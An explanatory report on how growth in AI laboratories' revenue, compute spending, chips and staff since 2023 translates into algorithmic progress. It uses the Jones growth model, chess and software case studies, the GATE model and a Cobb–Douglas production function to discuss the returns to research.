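# How growth in AI research funding and staff affects the pace of progress and the reliability of forecasts

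## What goes into AI research and how fast it has grown

The inputs to AI research are money, researchers, computing power and data. Spending, staff and computing power have all multiplied since 2023 at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many explanations of AI's rapid improvement, and many forecasts, start from that growth. Researchers disagree about how much it contributes to progress. Doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of new ideas, and a shortage of chips may keep researchers waiting to test them. AI systems also now do some of the research, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an input.

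In the usual account, an AI company pays researchers and rents computing power. The researchers use the computing power to run experiments, and whatever works becomes a better method for building AI models. The company then trains its next model with the better methods, normally on more computing power than the last one had, and the new model can do more. Customers pay for it, and the company spends some of that money on researchers and computing power again. Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, You and Bye (2026) describe this in *An update on AI’s most important number* as a feedback loop from better AI to revenue to computing power and back to better AI.

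Much of the money, though, pays for sales teams and the chips used to answer customers' questions rather than for research. Most of the work in measuring research inputs is therefore finding out what a published total includes.

### Basic terms

Training compute is the computation used to train one AI model, for example in the single large run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. Experimental compute is the computation used in research trials that do not produce a released model, such as training fifty small models to compare two ways of filtering data. Experimental compute can exceed training compute. It made up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to a note in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

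Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If it triples, the developer needs a third as much compute, so training a model of the same capability on the same chips takes 30 days instead of 90. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 12, and its model is as capable as one trained using the old methods with 12 times the compute.

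The two most important measures of AI capability, the output of this research, are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The overall score doesn't show how models compare on particular kinds of work. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

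### Money

Around 2013, Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure the size of the AI research field. They argued that funding, researcher-years and computing power matter more to a forecast than the number of years that have passed. They could not get those figures, so they counted papers, journals, conferences and prizes instead. Most counts put AI at around a tenth of computer science, but a count of organisations gave 63 per cent, which they called a puzzle. They estimated the US National Science Foundation's AI funding at $56 million for 2011 by guessing that a third of one division's budget went to the programme closest to AI. The number of AI papers had recently been growing by about 50 per cent every five years, or 8 per cent a year. They admitted that they had not looked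 closely enough at the growth in the number of researchers to give a meaningful estimate.

Company accounts now provide some of this information, at least for one laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing twice in November. Its computing power cost roughly $107 million a day in the third quarter, nearly twice MIRI's estimate for a full year of the American programme.

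Growth is now so fast that people in the field write it as a multiple, with 3x a year meaning that a quantity triples every year. Revenue has grown fastest. Estimates by You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. That is growth of 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and a pace of 7.5x a year in the first part of 2026.

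Accounting methods inflate these figures somewhat. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic records the full price. The difference is large because 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). Anthropic has also grown faster than OpenAI, so recording its sales at full price raises the combined growth rate.

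Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the summer, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue rose 47 per cent, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It had more than doubled in each of the previous two quarters. If the third-quarter pace lasts, revenue will still grow about 4.6x a year.

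Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how much a laboratory can spend on research, because much of the money comes from investors, and spending can exceed sales for as long as they agree to fund it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in capital by the end of June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the preceding six months. It expected another $84.6 billion from the share offering and a private placement, assuming the midpoint of the price range in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure well beyond what their current profits could pay for.

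Total spending is a better measure, but it includes costs other than research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on serving customers and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Its figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the companies' stock-market listing documents. Research computing made up 45 per cent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half, compared with 42 per cent at Anthropic. Serving customers took only 12 per cent at MiniMax and 3 per cent at Z.ai. Comparing the three companies by total spending would therefore understate how much research the smaller two do for their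 size.

The choice of period also matters when a company grows this quickly. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four and dividing by the same number of staff gives $12.8 million. Both figures are correct, but a growth rate that mixes the two methods is meaningless.

### Computing power

Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch's growth rates, published on 18 November, are 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

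The filing supports Epoch's figure. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. Together these numbers imply that spending rose from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts spending in the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

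The trend through this final data point is less certain. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the quarter's bill was for short-term compute. Growth since 2023 is about 4.2x a year with the full bill and about 3.4x without that part. Anthropic did buy the capacity, so it shouldn't be excluded entirely, but half of the final data point may come from a temporary rush to secure chips.

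Public figures on OpenAI's spending come from press reports and the company's own statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives a reported cloud bill of more than $15 billion for 2025, about three times that of 2024. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple again, but that is a plan, and the 2025 figure was reported before the year ended. Anthropic's commitments are larger and harder to interpret. The filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but Observer notes that much of it extends to 2045. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

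Only part of this computing goes to research. Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, finds in the filing that $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion presumably covers free users and the staff's own everyday use of Claude as well as research. By Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Research had the larger share the year before, so OpenAI's research computing must have grown more slowly than its total computing.

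A second problem with using dollars to measure computing power is that the price of computing falls, so a physical measure is needed too. OpenAI has disclosed its data-centre capacity in electrical power, which roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch converts the power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. By that measure, OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 to about 1.7 million, or 17 times as much in two years.

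Growth in spending understates growth in computing power. OpenAI's average capacity over 2025 (estimated as the midpoint between the start and end of the year) was about 4.3 times its 2024 average, while its spending roughly tripled, so a unit of computing cost about 30 per cent less than the year before. This estimate is rough, because Epoch's 90 per cent range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents and the spending figure comes from the press. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reports that compute costs are dropping steeply as chips and software improve, but that total spending is rising because usage is growing even faster.

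Counts of physical chips are also uncertain. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Meta's range, 0.6 to 1.6 million, is wide for the same reason. Epoch's estimates are 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. It is also unclear whose computing to count when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats this as a possible separate category for later.

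H100-equivalents measure only raw computing power, but chips have also improved in other ways. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6x in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Counting H100-equivalents therefore leaves out much of the gain for laboratories that now use agents in their research.

The industry as a whole has grown more slowly than its leading laboratories. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, so the company must have taken a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, which left OpenAI room to increase its share.

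### Researchers

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than spending on compute. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its staff therefore grew 2.7x a year over those 21 months, which matches the filing's figure of a rise of about 170 per cent in the latest twelve months.

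Estimates for the other laboratories come from outside sources. The LessWrong essay *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses numbers from market research firms to estimate growth of 2x a year for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for DeepMind. With Epoch's numbers, which come from media reports and are often lower, its estimates are 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. The filing's figure falls between the two estimates for Anthropic, so neither kind of source was badly wrong there, but the disagreement over OpenAI remains unresolved.

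All of these totals include people who do no research, and recent hiring leans heavily towards them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open positions at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having risen in a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Much of the rise was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 per cent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and only about 50 in research.

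If new hires followed the same pattern, research staff would be growing considerably more slowly than total headcount, but that assumption is very uncertain. Denain and Hutcheson point out that job postings describe the positions a company wants to fill, which may differ from the staff it has, and that one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. A laboratory may also recruit researchers in other ways. It is also unclear which jobs count as research. For example, Anthropic was looking for people to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting a score. This work contributes directly to the next model, whatever the department is called.

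Those environments are part of the fourth input, data, about which outsiders have the least information. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) had 27 openings for people who produce or label data by hand. Other laboratories also depend on such work but tend to contract it out, so no laboratory's headcount includes the people who do it.

Payroll gives more weight than headcount to the people a company values most, but it doesn't show whether a company has hired more people or is paying them more. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is at least about $1.2 million per employee a year, based on September's staff of 5,300, which was larger than the staff in those months. A dollar spent on chips buys more computing each year, but nothing similar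 has made researchers' time cheaper.

Staff counts also miss the work that AI systems do, so forecasts based only on them leave out whatever that work adds to research. Anthropic values its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the monthly value first exceeded personnel expenses, excluding stock awards, in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Using list prices probably overstates what this use adds to research. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served the customer, so a dollar of internal use at list price may take only about 15 cents of computing. Still, a 250-fold rise in nine months is very large at any price. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has also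 been growing quickly, recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### The inputs combined

Studies of research productivity often need a single number for the inputs. Research effort is one combined measure of research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. Anthropic's figures can show how it works. In 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, which gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41. If compute spending grows 4x a year and staff 2.7x, research effort grows by

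4^0.59 × 2.7^0.41 ≈ 3.4

or about 3.4x a year. Suppose that research staff only doubled each year, because so many of the new employees work in sales. The result drops to 3.0x. Suppose instead that staff did grow 2.7x but that each dollar bought 45 per cent more computing than the year before, as the rough figures for OpenAI imply. Then computing power grew 5.8x and research effort about 4.2x. None of these is a measurement of Anthropic's research effort. They show that the unresolved problems of counting, taken one at a time, can move the answer from 3x to more than 4x a year, and any estimate of how much progress a unit of effort yields inherits that uncertainty.

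| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 3.1x, then 4.7x | 2024, then 2025 | You and Bye |
| Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 7.5x (annual pace) | January to August 2026 | You and Bye |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4x | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | about 3x | 2024 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
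| Computing capacity, OpenAI (H100-equivalents) | about 4x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide per quarter | about 2.5x | 2024 to October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Staff, Anthropic | 2.7x | end of 2024 to September 2026 | calculated from IBTimes UK |
| Staff, OpenAI | 1.7x to 2x | multi-year trend | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Staff, Google DeepMind | 1.4x | multi-year trend | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

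## How much progress additional researchers produce

A laboratory that doubles its research staff will probably not progress twice as fast. Some of the new people will try ideas their colleagues are already trying. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. The economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model can include both effects, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

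### The Jones model

The model fits in one equation:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research, which can mean either the number of researchers or research effort, which also counts computing power.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the parallelisation penalty, and a lower λ means a heavier penalty. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the improvement made in a month. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the improvement by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

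The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a research team of constant size raises efficiency by a smaller percentage each year, because the problems left after each improvement are harder. The percentage could stay the same every year only if β were 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = L^λ · A^(−β)

Growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding researchers raises g_A, and the efficiency already achieved lowers it. Growth is steady when these two effects cancel. L^λ grows at λ times g_L, the growth rate of research effort, while A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting them equal gives

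λ·g_L = β·g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β)·g_L

The returns to research, λ/β, equal the growth rate of efficiency (g_A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (g_L). To keep efficiency tripling every year, research effort has to triple every year if the returns are 1, but only has to grow 1.7x a year if they are 2.

This last formula depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on the number itself. A field with a million researchers and a field with a thousand will have the same long-run growth rate if both expand equally fast and have the same λ and β, although the bigger field will be further ahead.

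### Worked examples

Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. These illustrative values make the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured them for AI.

If a laboratory doubles its research effort overnight and then lets it grow as before, the growth rate of efficiency immediately rises by about 41 per cent (a factor of 2^0.5), from 3x a year to 4.7x. The boost then wears off because the laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner. The growth rate is 20 per cent above its original value after one year and 11 per cent above it after two. In the long run it returns to 3x a year.

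The laboratory keeps its efficiency gains, though. Its efficiency is 38 per cent higher after one year than it would have been without the extra effort, 63 per cent higher after two, and eventually twice as high. At 3x a year, efficiency doubles in ln 2/ln 3 years, or about 7.6 months. Permanently doubling research effort therefore eventually puts the laboratory about 7.6 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and gaining most of that lead takes a couple of years.

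Suppose instead that research effort stops growing. L is now constant, so the growth rate of efficiency falls as A rises. If g0 is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze and t is the time since then in years, the equation gives

g_A = g0/(1 + β·g0·t)

With g0 = 1.10 and β = 0.5, the growth rate two years into a freeze on research effort is 1.10/(1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 2) ≈ 0.52, so efficiency is rising about 1.7x a year instead of 3x. Over those two years it has risen 4.4-fold, compared with ninefold if effort had kept tripling. In this example, the freeze slows progress quite quickly but doesn't stop it.

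Both results depend on λ and β separately, while long-run growth depends only on their ratio. The returns to research are 1 in every row of this table:

| λ and β | Immediate rise in the growth rate when effort doubles | Growth in efficiency two years after effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 19% | 2.0x a year |
| 0.5 each | 41% | 1.7x a year |
| 1 each | 100% | 1.4x a year |

Predicting what a large increase in hiring will achieve this year therefore requires λ. Unfortunately, λ is much harder to estimate than the returns to research, and an estimate of the returns doesn't determine it.

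### Chips and the American economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of industries, products and firms with the number of researchers working on them. Research effort rose while growth per researcher fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

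Chip ideas became harder to find, but only slowly compared with how much each one improved chips, so the returns to research were high. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it rose about a million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these increases (13.9 by 2.9) gives returns of about 4.8. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) uses a similar value for hardware, 5.2, which Tom Davidson estimated from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022.

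Returns to research are far lower in the American economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity (the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain) rose 1.41 per cent a year while research inputs rose 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate about 0.32, assuming λ is 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates about 0.25 by fitting a version of the Jones model with random noise to the same figures.

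The three estimates are similar, but they all depend on the assumption that the number of researchers drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested that assumption and could not confirm it. Productivity and research inputs both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, and 67 years of figures are about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The data are compatible with a λ of zero, which would mean that hiring researchers had no effect.

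Hardly anyone believes that, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from other sources. The number of researchers is also an estimate. Bloom and colleagues calculated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If that figure tracks the relevant research poorly, the estimated returns will be wrong however long the data series is.

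### Chess programs and other software

AI research is probably closer to other software research than to the whole economy, and among software fields, computer chess has the best records. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors propose changes, and a network of computers called Fishtest plays games to find out whether each change helps. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests per day. They measured output by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

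Their best estimates are a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, fairly close to the illustrative values above. With this λ, doubling the number of tests would immediately speed up progress by 31 per cent. The returns to research are estimated at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is well within the margin of error. This time the number of tests does seem to matter. If it had no influence, including it would improve the model's fit this much by chance only about four times in a thousand.

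Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a valid estimate of returns only when growth is steady. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and its tests 23 per cent, so this shortcut gives returns of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.83. With returns of 0.83, tests growing 23 per cent a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish was presumably growing faster because it was a young project with easy improvements left. Its efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to judge positions.

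Even the careful estimate has a problem that more data won't fix. People may run more tests when the program looks promising, so the number of tests may partly result from progress instead of causing it. Economists usually handle this by finding a variable that changes the input without otherwise affecting the result. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but didn't find a good one.

Much less data was available for four other kinds of software. The input was the number of people who had written relevant papers, and the output was a single number for each field, its average rate of improvement. The model has at least three unknowns, so estimating them meant starting with a broad guess about their values and narrowing it with that one observation.

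| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on Atari games | 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

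All four medians are above 1, a threshold that becomes important if AI systems take over the research. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, describes none of these results as statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The discrepancy matters little because the SAT figure has the weakest basis of the four. Erdil and colleagues combined a remark in another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

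With one observation per field, nobody can check whether the Jones model describes these fields. Epoch AI sensibly puts more weight on chess, but the chess data cover the history of only one program, and improving a language model is very different from improving a chess program.

### Estimates for AI

For AI itself, researchers first need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, which they can't observe directly. They usually infer it from how much better models have become than their training compute alone would predict, so any error in the compute estimates causes an error in the efficiency estimate. Good figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024.

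Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI training has become more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved 3x a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 1.5x a year for small training runs and 2.5x for the largest. For the whole training process, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, one estimate from 2025 is 3.5x a year and one from 2026 is 10x. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

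Some of the spread reflects real differences in what these studies measure. A method that improves only the final stages of training counts in an estimate for the whole process but not in one for pretraining. Studies also tend to count better training data as algorithmic progress. If laboratories paid for that data, part of the apparently high return to research came from spending on data.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered evidence from several fields on how fast AI software becomes more efficient. The computing needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the game Dota, though these faster rates come from rougher studies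 of shorter periods. For language models, the estimated doubling time was eight months for training, with an interval of five to 14, and about four months when measured by the cost of running a model. Eth and Davidson expected the training figure to be too slow, because it left out improvements made after pretraining, and the running-cost figure to be too fast, because it included cheaper hardware. They settled on a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth in efficiency each year.

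They then compared software progress with the growth in human researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster, which implies returns above 1. This result depends heavily on counting only people as the input, which attributes to them any progress that came from extra computing power. Anthropic's staff grew 2.7x a year, so efficiency growth of 4x a year would give returns of ln 4/ln 2.7, or 1.4. If research effort including computing power grew 4.2x a year, the top of the rough range for Anthropic, the same efficiency growth would give returns of 0.97.

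The relevant workforce may be the whole field rather than one company's staff, because laboratories learn from published papers and from people who move between them. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one, since it starts from almost nothing. Using the narrow count therefore makes the returns to additional researchers look lower.

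Cunningham and colleagues get a ratio of 1 between the growth rates of efficiency and research effort because they assume that both triple each year (ln 3/ln 3). The efficiency figure is the 2024 estimate for pretraining. For research effort, they assume that staff grows about 3x a year, based on sources that give a range of 2x to 3x, and that experimental compute also grows about 3x, based on a figure for the world's supply of chips. They don't know how laboratories divide their spending between staff and compute, but the split doesn't affect the result if both grow 3x.

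They present this as a very rough calibration, and a small change in either number moves the answer. The table below combines the efficiency estimates they list with growth in research effort of 3x and 4.2x a year:

| Efficiency growth | Returns if effort grows 3x a year | Returns if effort grows 4.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (pretraining, largest runs) | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
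| 3.5x (whole process) | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| 10x (whole process) | 2.10 | 1.60 |

The estimate of returns depends more on the efficiency figure than on the assumption about effort. The 10x figure implies returns well above 1 on either assumption, while the pretraining figures alone imply returns of 1 or below. The pretraining and staff figures also cover different periods, since the tripling of pretraining efficiency describes models from 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures start in 2022.

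### When growth isn't steady

Every entry in that table was calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, the method that gave a wrong estimate for Stockfish. Under the Jones equation, this ratio is lower than the true returns when progress is speeding up and higher when progress is slowing down.

In the worked examples, the true returns are always 1, but dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort in a single year can give a badly misleading estimate. When the laboratory freezes its effort, efficiency continues to rise, so the ratio is infinite. If the laboratory instead starts increasing effort ninefold every year, efficiency at first still grows at its old rate of 3x a year, so the ratio is 0.5.

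Cunningham and colleagues defend the method by arguing that algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. That defence is reasonable for the years up to 2023 but weaker for 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort has started to grow faster. A ratio calculated from this year's figures could therefore be too low, even if every input were correct.

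When efficiency and effort both rise at constant rates, researchers can estimate λ/β, the returns to research, but not λ or β separately, much as with American productivity. They therefore cannot tell what a sudden doubling of staff would do. To estimate λ, they need to see how progress changes when effort jumps or stalls. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers.

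Until someone runs such an experiment, the chess value of about 0.4 is the best-supported guess for λ, but the chess study used tests as its input. A test uses computing power, and one contributor can submit many, so the value is closer to a measure of what additional experiments achieve. Additional people could achieve more if they brought better ideas, or less if they had to wait for the same computers.

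### What additional money buys

A government or an investor supplies money, and a doubled budget doesn't automatically mean twice as much research. *GATE* includes this extra step. *GATE* has the same structure as the Jones model, but the input to software research is dollars. Its developers start with the chess value of λ, rounded to 0.4, which they describe as the return to human labour even though the study counted tests. They multiply it by 0.35, the percentage by which research labour grows when spending grows by 1 per cent:

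0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The elasticity of the growth rate with respect to money is 0.14. If the budget doubles, research labour rises by 27 per cent (a factor of 2^0.35) and the growth rate of software efficiency rises by about 10 per cent (a factor of 2^0.14). That is a quarter of the 41 per cent in the worked example, mostly because of the 0.35 exponent. *GATE* cites no source for that exponent.

The value should be below 1 because when several laboratories raise their budgets at once, they compete for the same people, and some of the money goes into higher pay. To estimate worldwide spending on AI software research at the start of 2025, *GATE* assumed 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. Anthropic's personnel costs are at least $1.2 million per employee a year. Not all of those employees do research, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the new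 money has gone into higher pay.

Researcher quality is harder to account for. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by wages to correct for pay. Erdil and colleagues object that this may not be enough, because the last person a company hires may be less productive than the average one. If laboratories recruit the best people first, doubling the staff produces less than twice the research. Very high salaries could have the opposite effect by drawing unusually able people out of physics or finance. None of the estimates for AI adjusts for researcher quality, so a low λ may reflect weaker recruits as well as duplicated work.

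The 0.35 also matters in the long run. *GATE* sets β at 0.32, which it gets by dividing 0.4 by returns of 1.25, a rough average across the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. The returns to money are therefore 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. A permanent doubling of the budget would eventually leave software 35 per cent more efficient, compared with 100 per cent in the worked example. The model starts with software efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 70 per cent a year, and research budgets would have to grow about fivefold every year to sustain that.

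These values suit spending on salaries better than spending on chips. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a laboratory that spends most of its research budget on computing may get more from additional money than *GATE* implies. How much more depends on whether computing power is the main limit on its research.

*GATE* treats the 0.14 as uncertain. Its low case multiplies a λ of 0.25 by a money-to-labour elasticity of 0.25, which gives 0.0625. One table lists 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the bottom of the range, but the two are apparently swapped, since the model's other parameters use 0.14. Doubling the budget speeds up software progress by about 4 per cent in the low case and by 100 per cent in the high case, where both elasticities are 1.

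## Whether researchers can make progress without more computing power

A laboratory that hires more researchers without buying more chips may gain very little. The new researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and so need less computing power, or they might wait longer for the same machines. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if neither is much use alone.

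With a fixed supply of chips, companies could still run experiments and train new models on the machines they have, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. Researchers disagree about how much slower progress would be.

### A first estimate from payrolls

The simplest formula that combines the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

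Y is the output of research, K is computing power and L is the number of researchers. A stands for everything else that affects productivity, whereas in the Jones model it stands for algorithmic efficiency. The exponents are elasticities, so a 1 per cent increase in computing power raises output by α per cent.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) sets α at 0.20. At this value, doubling computing power alone raises output by 15 per cent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), while doubling researchers alone raises it by 74 per cent (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

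The value of 0.20 for α comes from payroll data, not from fitting the history of AI. In economic theory, a company that picks the best mix of inputs in a competitive market pays each input a share of its income equal to that input's exponent, so payroll's share is 1−α. In American companies that sell research and development services, payroll is about 80 per cent of value added, compared with about 55 per cent in the economy as a whole.

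Douglas and Verstyuk then compared the formula with five decades of data. For K they estimated the power of the computers installed in the United States, and for L they counted computer scientists and systems analysts. Their output measures were AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, two standard tests of language and image models, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. They adjusted only one constant for each measure. The formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents, but only 66 to 79 per cent in the other measures.

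An α of 0.20 explains why papers and patents doubled only every ten years although computing power doubled about every two. Each doubling of computing power counts as a fifth of a doubling in output, so output needs five of them, or ten years. (This shortcut ignores growth in the number of researchers, which the full calculation includes.)

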